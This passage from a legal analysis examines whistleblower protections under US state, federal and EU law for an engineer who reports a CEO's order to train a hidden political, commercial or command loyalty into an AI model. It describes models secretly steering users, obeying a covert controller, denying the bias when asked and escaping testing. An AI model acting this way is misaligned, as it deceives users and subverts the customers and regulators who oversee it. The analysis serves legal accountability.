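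The claim "We do not train our models to favour any party" is different because it describes what the company did. A court could find it false by reading the chief executive's order, without deciding whether any summary of a tax bill was fair. Some developers publish similar statements. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, the models were not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own.

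A company would normally defend such a document as a description of its aims, which a model may fail to meet. That defence works if the training went wrong, but not if the company secretly aimed for the opposite, and the engineer is the person who knows that it did.

A company's denial can matter as much as its promises. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a company's public replies to criticism of its factories could be commercial speech, subject to the state's advertising laws. Suppose a newspaper finds the bias and the company calls it a coincidence. If the engineer knows that the order caused the bias, the denial may itself be a violation to report.

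The denial may even come from the model itself. AuditBench trained its test models not to confess, and a competent conspirator would probably do the same. A customer who asks the assistant whether it favours its owner would then get a false answer about the product. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong account of its refund rules. The decision does not bind a California court, but it is hard to see why a company that trained its model to lie should be treated more leniently than one whose chatbot made a mistake.

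In the command version, the relevant promises concern control and confidentiality. A company that sells a model to businesses has usually told them that they decide what the model does and who sees their data. Both statements are false if the model secretly follows the chief executive's orders. In 2009, the FTC took a similar view of Sears, which had invited customers to install software that would track their "online browsing" but disclosed only deep in a licence agreement that the software monitored nearly everything they did online. If the deceived customer is a government agency, federal contract-fraud law fits better than consumer law.

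### If the company has said nothing

Many companies will have avoided making any specific promise, particularly one their leaders plan to break. The law on failing to disclose is less settled, and it differs across the three versions.

Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, identifies *International Harvester* (1984) as the main obstacle at federal level. In that case, about tractors that could spray hot fuel over their drivers, the FTC refused to treat a "pure omission" as deceptive because the idea would have no limit. But it recognised that offering a product for sale can imply that the product is reasonably fit for its intended use, and that silence can make this implied claim false.

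The commissioners later disagreed about how that applies to hidden commercial steering. Lenovo had sold laptops with preinstalled software that inserted shopping advertisements into web pages. When the FTC settled the case in 2017, the commissioners agreed that Lenovo should have told customers that the software intercepted their web traffic, but they were divided on whether its silence about the advertisements was also deceptive.

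By that reasoning, the command version is deceptive even if the company never mentioned control, since a model that works against its user is not fit for use. The commercial version resembles Lenovo's advertisements, except that users cannot see a slant the way they can see a pop-up. Moriarty suggests that users may reasonably expect an assistant to serve only their interests when it recommends products. However, favouring one's own products is not unlawful in itself. The FTC investigated Google for promoting its own services over rivals' in search results and closed that part of the case in 2013 without charges, although it was considering harm to competition, not whether Google had misled anyone.

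Under California law, a company's silence is generally fraudulent only if it had a duty to speak. Courts have found a duty where a company tells half the truth, actively conceals a material fact, or alone knows a material fact that customers cannot discover. Hidden loyalties seem to fit the last two cases. But in *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), the federal appeals court for California held that Mars did not have to disclose on its chocolate labels that child labour might have produced the cocoa, because this did not affect the chocolate's function. The engineer would have to argue that giving impartial advice is part of an assistant's function. That argument is persuasive when someone asks which accounting program to buy, but less so for a political slant in a product that most customers use to write code and emails.

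A regulator might avoid the problem by calling the practice unfair instead of deceptive. Under section 5, an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has shown some interest in using this power against nondisclosure. In August it proposed treating undisclosed personalised prices as potentially deceptive or unfair where customers would not expect them, according to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing* (2026). Overpaying for accounting software is a similar injury, but receiving a slanted summary of a bill is much harder to describe as one.

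These doubts matter less to an employee who reports the conduct than they would to a prosecutor. Section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to believe the law was violated, and an engineer can reasonably take either side of a question on which FTC commissioners have disagreed. The doubts matter a great deal to an employee who only refuses to take part, because under *Nejadian* the judge must decide whether the silent bias really was unlawful.

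### The FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy

The FTC recently proposed a view that would help the engineer a good deal. An executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws gave the agency 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a draft almost four months after the deadline. The draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and comments closed on 31 July. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* reported that the agency had not said when it might adopt a final version, and it seems not to have adopted one by December.

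According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the draft's reasoning is that AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems try to give users what they ask for as accurately as technology allows. A company that deliberately steers its model towards an undisclosed goal may therefore be deceiving users. Ordinary errors do not count as deception. One of the FTC's examples, a company that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers for ideological reasons, is almost exactly the political version of covert manipulation.

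A company could escape liability by disclosing the steering, but not in small print. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) quotes the draft as requiring a disclosure that would "clearly and conspicuously dispel" the idea that the system aims for the best answer, so a company could not meet the requirement while keeping a model's loyalty secret.

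There are good reasons to doubt that courts would accept this theory, which would read a promise of neutrality into every general-purpose assistant and so largely erase the distinction between broken promises and silence. The FTC relies on marketing lines from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sayyed replies that it cannot extract one uniform promise from different companies' slogans without evidence, such as surveys, of how customers understand them. The FTC also cites a finding that over 90 percent of users do not check AI answers, but Sayyed points out that this shows people rely on the answers, not that they believe anything about how the company trained the model. The draft itself concedes that users often expect a system to pursue several goals at once.

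A group of State Attorneys General (2026) opposed the draft for a different reason, arguing that it wrongly assumes AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. If they are right, it is harder to argue that a reasonable user expects neutrality from a company that never promised it.

The draft is also one-sided. Its examples of ideological steering all involve progressive causes, so the FTC might not be eager to act on a report from an engineer whose chief executive shares the administration's politics. Sayyed argues, surely correctly, that the deception test applies whichever way a bias leans. Section 1102.5 still covers a report of a suspected section 5 violation if the FTC takes no action, and the engineer could send the report to California's Attorney General instead. Courts may also limit, on free-speech grounds, how far any agency can police a model's slant.

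The draft is not binding, and it is useful to the engineer mainly as evidence that their belief was reasonable. A unanimous FTC has said in it that secretly steering a model may be deceptive, so an employer would find it difficult to call an employee unreasonable for thinking the same. The agency has otherwise been relaxing its approach to AI. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* describes its decision to set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing company, as a move away from theories that burden innovation. The FTC still pursues deceptive claims about AI products, so a report of false claims is the most likely to lead to action. According to PYMNTS, the FTC has no test for telling an honest error from deliberate steering. An employee who witnessed an order to steer the model could supply proof that it was deliberate.

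### New York and the states with weaker laws

New York's equivalent, section 740 of its Labor Law, once protected only employees who reported a violation that endangered public health or safety. In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), the state's highest court held that it did not cover a report of fraudulent billing. An amendment that took effect in January 2022 extended protection to reports of anything the employee reasonably believes violates the law. The section also protects reports of what the employee reasonably believes is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal.

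Consumer deception falls under the first of these protections, since New York also prohibits deceptive business practices. The protection for reports of danger would also apply to the command version if the model ran part of a hospital or a power grid. It could apply to the commercial version if the owner sold medicines and the model steered patients towards an unsuitable one. It would not cover a slanted summary of a tax bill. Unlike SB 53, section 740 sets no minimum number of casualties.

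New York's law is broader than California's in two other ways. It covers individuals who work for the business as independent contractors, so a freelance rater of training examples could qualify. It also protects employees who object to or refuse to take part in practices they reasonably believe are unlawful, so they avoid the problem in *Nejadian*. However, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body.

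The engineer would have much less protection in Texas, where several AI companies have large offices. The state's whistleblower statute covers public employees, and in *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998) the Texas Supreme Court declined to create a general protection for private ones. Private employees can still rely on *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), which protects an employee fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. In that case, a deckhand said he was fired for refusing to pump his boat's bilges into the water. An engineer fired for reporting the order, or for refusing it and for some other reason as well, would have no claim under this rule.

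The need for a crime is another obstacle. Some false advertising is a crime in Texas, but the chief executive told the engineer to train a model, not to write an advertisement. Georgia, like Texas, has no general whistleblower statute for private employees. Courts usually apply the law of the state where the employee works, so an engineer working remotely from Austin may not be able to rely on California's law, even if the company and chief executive are in San Francisco.

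## Can securities and government-contract fraud laws protect the whistleblower?

Federal whistleblower laws apply in Texas as well as California, so an engineer whom state law doesn't protect may still have some protection. No federal law in force mentions hidden loyalties, but several protect employees who report fraud, and a company that conceals a loyalty may be defrauding its investors, its customers or the government. An engineer at a listed company has good protection for reporting such a fraud, even to a manager. An engineer at a private company generally has to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to be protected by federal securities law. If the company sells the model to federal agencies, the laws on contract fraud also apply, and they suit the political version much better than securities law does.

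### When a hidden loyalty defrauds investors

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a privately held blood-testing company, with deceiving investors who had given it more than $700 million. AI companies raise far more than that privately. According to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026.

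The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5. But a company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and its risks in a registration statement, and an AI company can hardly do that without discussing how its models behave. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 filing that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as IBTimes Australia reported in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was concealing a loyalty in its models. If the engineer's company published the same warning after the chief executive's order, it would be telling investors about possible accidents while hiding something it had done on purpose. In 2021 the federal appeals court for California let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, on a related theory. Alphabet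 had reported no material change in its risks after discovering a flaw that exposed Google+ users' data.

The false statement must also be material. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), this requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think the truth significantly altered the total mix of available information. The person responsible must also have intended to deceive or, in most courts, have been reckless. An order to keep the loyalty secret is strong evidence of intent, but the staff who draft the company's filings may know nothing about it, and courts disagree about when an executive's knowledge makes the company's own statement fraudulent. A public offering removes most of this difficulty, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a material falsehood in its registration statement even if nobody intended to deceive.

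The command version is the easiest to call material. Investors in a listed company are entitled to know who controls it, and the disclosures can be detailed. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share and that a trust elects four of the seven directors. A chief executive who secretly commanded the company's models would have a power that no such disclosure mentions, and its discovery could drive away bank and government customers. It would also make promises about control misleading. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems "will remain under human control", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on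 AI safety after record IPO*. In the command version, that promise would be literally true but deceptive, because the human in control would not be the one investors had in mind.

Whether the commercial version is material depends on how much money it brings in. Investors would not care much if a rigged assistant sold a few extra copies of its owner's accounting program, but they would care if the company credited its growth to the quality of its software when the growth came from an assistant that steered people away from rivals.

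The securities-fraud argument is weakest when the manipulation is political. A political slant matters to investors only if its exposure would drive away customers or prompt regulators to act. Vague corporate statements about fairness help little more here than in consumer law, and courts have been sceptical of lawsuits over phrases like Goldman Sachs's claim that integrity was at the heart of its business. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure" is more specific, but it concerned the pace at which the company trains and releases models, not the politics of their answers.

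The SEC's cases about artificial intelligence leave little doubt that false claims about an AI system can be securities fraud, at private companies as well as listed ones. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants, which needed human help with most orders. Three months later it sued the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, who allegedly raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI made purchases that contract workers were making by hand. These cases are only partly relevant to covert manipulation, because all of them concerned companies that overstated what their technology could do, while a company whose model has a hidden loyalty conceals something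 the model does.

Volkswagen is a better comparison. In 2019 the SEC sued the carmaker for selling bonds to American investors while senior executives knew that its diesel cars carried software to cheat emissions tests. Like a hidden loyalty, the software was deliberately built into the product and designed to escape testing. But by the time the SEC sued, regulators had already made the cheating enormously expensive for Volkswagen, so its importance to investors was obvious, whereas an engineer who reports a loyalty before release can only estimate the damage.

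### Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of any SEC rule or federal law on shareholder fraud. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, receives the retaliation complaints and publishes the section's text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

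Wire fraud matters most here because it covers deceiving customers as well as investors. It is a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically. In *Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board* (2013), the federal appeals court in Denver held that an employee of a listed company who reports wire fraud doesn't have to show harm to shareholders. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who uses a material lie to induce a sale commits wire fraud even without intending the buyer to lose money. A company that sells subscriptions by promising that it has not trained its model to favour anyone could therefore commit wire fraud in all three versions, even if the subscription is worth its price. If the company has promised nothing, the engineer again has the problem that its silence may not be fraud.

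Section 806 covers reports to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct. It does not list state officials or journalists. An engineer who writes only to California's Attorney General has protection under state law but probably not under section 806.

Section 806 applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or have to file regular reports with it, and to subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. It has covered Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft since the start of the AI boom. Coverage grew in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, listed in June and Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after an $81.3 billion offering (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Courts have held that section 806 does not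 protect employees who work abroad, which would probably exclude a Google DeepMind engineer in London.

OpenAI is the main exception among the large American developers. It filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026 but said it had not decided on the timing, and it seems to have still been private in December. Filing a confidential draft does not bring a company under section 806, because the duty to file regular reports normally begins when the registration statement takes effect.

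An OpenAI employee might still rely on the section's coverage of contractors. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a private contractor to a public company may not retaliate against its own employees for reporting fraud. Jackie Lawson, who is not the Lawson of the paint case, worked for a private firm that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. Many listed companies buy OpenAI's models, so in a loose sense OpenAI is a contractor to all of them. But the government argued in *Lawson* that the protection applies to a contractor only in its role as contractor to the public company, and the Court did not decide exactly how far the protection extends.

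A later decision, *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), suggests how those limits could defeat the engineer's claim. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the claim of a man who had reported that his private employer was overcharging the drug company Merck. Merck was a public company, but the judge thought that Congress had meant to stop frauds by public companies on their shareholders, not frauds against public companies. By that reasoning, an engineer would have no claim for reporting that a model secretly cheats its listed customers, but would have a stronger case for reporting that it helps a listed customer mislead its own investors.

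### Proving retaliation after *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray's experience at the bank UBS was similar to the engineer's. His job was to publish independent research for the bank's customers, and he complained of being pressured to skew it. UBS laid him off five or six months later. He won before a jury, but the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, overturned the verdict because he had not proved that UBS meant to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee does not have to prove this, only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then carries the same heavier burden of proof as under SB 53.

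Murray still lost when the case returned to the Second Circuit. The court agreed with UBS that the trial judge should not have let the jury find for Murray if his complaints merely "tended to affect" the decision to fire him. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025) quotes the court's new test, under which the report "must actually cause or help cause" the dismissal. The Supreme Court refused to hear a second appeal in November 2025. Murray argued that at least ten other federal appeals courts use the broader wording. If he is right, an engineer in New York now has a harder case than one in San Francisco, especially if the company waits a few months and includes the engineer in a round of layoffs.

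Employees must complain to OSHA within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. If the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the employee can take the case to a jury in federal court. An employee who wins gets the job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Employers cannot enforce an agreement signed before the dispute that would send these claims to private arbitration, whereas SB 53 leaves such agreements in force.

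### Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits retaliation by any "employer", publicly traded or not, but protects only a "whistleblower", which the U.S. Code defines as someone who has given the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. Paul Somers had reported his suspicions to senior managers at Digital Realty, a property company, but had not yet contacted the SEC when he lost his job. The Supreme Court ruled against him 9–0 in 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

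An engineer at a private company who complains to the chief executive, is fired, and only then writes to the SEC is too late for Dodd-Frank's protection. Even an engineer who wrote to the SEC first may not be protected if the company retaliates only for the internal complaint. Dodd-Frank protects internal reports where another securities law, chiefly Sarbanes-Oxley, already protects them, and for most private companies no such law does. Since 2020, SEC rules have also required whistleblowers to report to the agency in writing.

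Dodd-Frank gives a whistleblower who meets these conditions stronger protection than Sarbanes-Oxley in some respects. The employee can sue directly in federal court and recover double the lost pay. The deadline is three years after learning the relevant facts, and at most six years after the retaliation, instead of 180 days. But Dodd-Frank does not ban arbitration agreements for these claims, and federal appeals courts have enforced them. An engineer at a listed company who tells both the SEC and a manager can use either law.

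The SEC also pays whistleblowers whose original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. They receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Any individual can qualify, so a contractor who rates training examples could claim an award even without protection as an employee. A whistleblower with a lawyer can apply anonymously, though the SEC must learn the person's identity before it pays. Frances Haugen of Facebook and Peiter Zatko of Twitter both filed complaints with the SEC.

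An engineer who reports to the SEC may not receive an award. Delphia and Global Predictions together paid less than half of the $1 million threshold for an award, so a tip about either would have earned nothing. The SEC must also decide to bring a case, and it may see little reason to do so over a political slant that never affected the share price. An engineer who trained the loyalty into the model before reporting it could also be penalized, since the SEC's whistleblower regulation includes a rule titled "No amnesty". A criminal conviction related to the case rules out an award.

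### OpenAI's agreements and Rule 21F-17

Many companies ask employees to sign agreements that, read literally, would forbid them to tell the SEC anything. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC (2011) adopted with its other whistleblower rules, prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any SEC whistleblower award.

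OpenAI's agreements became the best-known example in AI. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the non-disparagement terms that William Saunders later described to the Senate. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the terms. In July the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about a wider set of OpenAI's contracts. They alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, that employees had to waive their right to whistleblower awards, and that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.

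If the complaint described the contracts accurately, they very probably broke Rule 21F-17, since the SEC had penalised other companies for similar terms. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman in August asking for the agreements, and the following year he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The SEC appears to have announced no action against OpenAI, but it rarely says publicly that it has opened or closed an investigation, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show what it thought of the complaint.

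Only the SEC can enforce Rule 21F-17, and the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities violations. Even if a confidentiality agreement complies with the rule, the company may still be able to enforce it against someone who tells a state regulator about consumer deception, unless another law prevents this.

### Models sold to the US government

The False Claims Act makes a company liable for knowingly submitting a false claim for payment to the federal government. A bill can be false even if the company delivered what it charged for. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a company can defraud the government by requesting payment while concealing that it has broken an important requirement. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove specific intent to defraud. But the breach must be material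 to the government's decision to pay, and *Escobar* made that hard to prove. A clause calling the requirement a condition of payment isn't enough, and if an agency learns of the breach and keeps paying, the requirement probably wasn't material.

Covert political manipulation of a model may breach a federal contract requirement. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on putting the principles into contracts. A company that agrees to such a term and then secretly trains its model to favour its owner's politics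 has directly breached it, and a statement to the agency that the model complies would be a false certification.

This protection has gaps. The order binds only executive agencies, so it would not cover a congressional office that bought the slanted assistant, and it lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems. Vendors can show compliance with documents such as system prompts, specifications and test results, which may not reveal a preference in the weights. The order's only ideological examples are progressive. If an administration learned that a model favored its own politics and kept paying, the company could cite *Escobar* and argue that neutrality had never mattered to the customer.

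The other two versions would have to breach different contract terms. The command version would almost certainly breach a contract's security and data-handling provisions. In 2025 Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies genetic-sequencing machines with insecure software. The Justice Department treated the claims for payment as false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses, and that reasoning would help an engineer whose chief executive had not yet used the hidden access. Steering an agency towards the owner's other products might breach federal conflict-of-interest rules for contractors, though much would depend on what the agency used the model for.

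The False Claims Act's retaliation clause protects employees, contractors and agents, so it would cover the outside raters whom California's legislators removed from SB 53's protections. It protects lawful steps towards a lawsuit under the Act and other efforts to stop a violation. An engineer who objects internally that the company is about to sell a rigged model to an agency therefore has a good argument for protection, even if the company has not yet billed the agency. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and the whistleblower has three years to sue.

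A private person can also sue under the Act on the government's behalf. The case begins under seal while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. The company may have to pay triple damages, of which the whistleblower usually receives 15 to 30 percent. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* that the Constitution does not allow these suits. Most other courts have rejected that argument. It does not affect retaliation claims, which employees bring on their own behalf.

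Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code gives employees of federal contractors and subcontractors a second protection. It covers reports of a breach of law related to a federal contract, gross mismanagement of one, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or an "abuse of authority". Abuse of authority includes an arbitrary use of power inconsistent with the agency's mission or the performance of the contract. This definition closely fits a chief executive who secretly commands an agency's model, and an engineer who reports this doesn't have to show that anyone submitted a false bill.

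The report can go to Congress, an inspector general, the agency's contract officials, law enforcement, or a company manager responsible for dealing with misconduct. Anyone who suffers retaliation complains first to the agency's inspector general and can sue if the agency refuses relief or takes too long. The company cannot use an arbitration agreement to prevent the lawsuit. A similar statute covers contractors to the Pentagon and NASA.

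The main exception to Section 4712 is intelligence work. The section does not cover reports by contractors' employees about the activities of intelligence agencies, or about matters they discovered while working for one. A separate law protects reports to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, but employees must rely on administrative review and cannot sue their employer. If a model used by intelligence analysts was "blind" to anything that might incriminate the chief executive, an engineer who reported it would have a weaker remedy than one who reported biased shopping advice at a listed company.

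## Would a hidden loyalty break the EU AI Act or the Digital Services Act?

A hidden loyalty would almost certainly break at least one of these laws once the company has released the model in the European Union, although neither mentions hidden loyalties. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, applies to any company that places a model on the European market, including a developer in California. The engineer would often struggle to show the kind of harm that the Act's ban on manipulative AI requires. The company would more clearly break the Act's documentation rules, because it must record for regulators what it designed the model to do. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines, covers few AI products but deals more directly with political slant. An older consumer protection directive fits the commercial version of a hidden loyalty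 better than either law. A separate whistleblower directive determines whether EU law protects an engineer who reports such a breach.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It forbids companies to market or use an AI system if all of the following are true:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
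- these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks the AI Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is more.

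Selling rigged advice as impartial is a deceptive technique in any ordinary sense, and the chief executive's order is good evidence of purpose. The engineer doesn't have to show that the executive meant to change anyone's decisions, because the ban also covers systems that merely have that effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces this extension to the European Parliament's amendments.

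The loyalty would differ from ordinary advertising because people can usually recognise an advertisement and discount it, and the chief executive wants the loyalty kept secret so that they can't. The company would still defend it as only advertising. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative, although the guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025) notes in *Prohibited AI practices*.

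Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. It includes financial and economic harm, according to the law firm Freshfields, but paying €20 too much for accounting software is hardly a significant loss. The engineer could argue that the ban also covers harm to a "group of persons", so small losses to millions of customers should be added together. This argument has a better chance under the AI Act than under SB 53, because Article 5 sets no minimum loss and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. If the owner sold medicines or loans, one bad recommendation might cause significant harm.

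The political version fits the ban less well. A voter who relies on slanted summaries may well vote differently, but the Act's explanation of the ban refers to people's health and finances, not to the fairness of elections. In *Regulating the Unseen*, a study of AI-enabled disinformation, Denemark (2025) calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous. The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings extra duties, but those duties do not apply yet. It determines a system's intended purpose largely from what the provider says in instructions and marketing, and no company would mention a secret purpose there.

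In the command version, the engineer's case depends on what the model does for the chief executive. The harm is easy to describe if the model conceals a fault in a hospital's records or passes a rival's plans to its owner. If it does nothing until the executive needs it, the engineer can only argue that harm is reasonably likely. The AI Act also excludes AI systems that customers use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a model that deceived a European intelligence agency would probably fall outside it.

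Timing is a problem in all three versions. The Act does not apply to researching, testing and developing a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains. So nobody has yet broken Article 5 when the chief executive gives the order, or even while the engineer's colleagues carry it out.

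When EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, they banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, starting that December, but added nothing about hidden loyalties.

### Transparency to users and to regulators

Article 50 contains the Act's best-known transparency rules, but none of them helps the engineer. A company must tell people that they are talking to an AI system and mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest without human review, must disclose that it is artificial. A chatbot could comply with all of this and still favour its owner in every answer, because Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose whose interests the content serves.

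Article 53, which covers general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks), is much more useful. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. Under an annex to the Act, the documentation must include the key design choices in training, the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". If a company trains a model to favour its owner and leaves this out, its documentation lacks a central part of what the Act requires. This is true whether the owner wants to sell software, win elections or control customers' systems.

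The order and the documentation together are therefore enough, and the engineer doesn't need to prove harm or show that anyone believed a promise of neutrality. In theory, the company could comply by recording the loyalty accurately in the documentation, which the Act doesn't require it to publish, and hoping that the AI Office never asked to see it. A chief executive who wanted secrecy would be unlikely to take that risk.

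The Act also requires developers to give businesses that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A bank that built a customer service system on the command model would not have been told the model's most important limitation, which is that it does not always act in the bank's interest.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is more, for breaking these rules or for giving it misleading information.

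### Is it "harmful manipulation" under the Code of Practice?

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, poses such risk. Developers of these models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise from how they develop the model. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, is a voluntary way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

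Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example.

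The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful manipulation as the strategic use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect. The political version matches this description closely, including in the example of the legislative assistant, whose employer votes on tax bills.

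It is less certain whether the category covers a loyalty that the developer intended. The chapter seems to have been written for two other situations, one where an outsider uses a persuasive model for propaganda and one where the model manipulates people without anyone instructing it to. The Act also defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The company could argue that a slant doesn't meet this definition because it comes from the owner's preferences and anyone could train it into a weak model.

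That argument is weaker than it looks, because nothing in the description of harmful manipulation excludes the developer as the manipulator. Under the chapter, signatories also have to consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and a tendency to deceive users is dangerous in a frontier model because the model is persuasive and widely used. The wording therefore probably covers an intended political loyalty. The loss-of-control category is an alternative for the command version, since it refers to people losing the ability to direct a model reliably, but it raises the same question as SB 53's wording on evading control. Steering shoppers towards an accounting program is probably too minor to be a systemic risk, unless it distorts a whole market.

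The Code's procedure is a bigger weakness than its wording. The developer identifies the risks, runs the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable, so a chief executive who has ordered the manipulation can make sure that nobody tests for it. Article 55 only requires the company to assess and reduce the risk, and does not ban the manipulation itself.

Signatories to the Code of Practice must still send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, covering how they intend the model to behave and which principles it should follow. A company that submitted the public version of those principles after giving its staff a secret one would have misled the regulator in writing. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but the false report would be strong evidence of a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act.

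### Which chatbots does the Digital Services Act cover?

The DSA regulates services that carry, store or help people find other people's content. It fits chatbots awkwardly because they write their own answers, and it generally doesn't cover models sold to businesses through an API. Its strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated.

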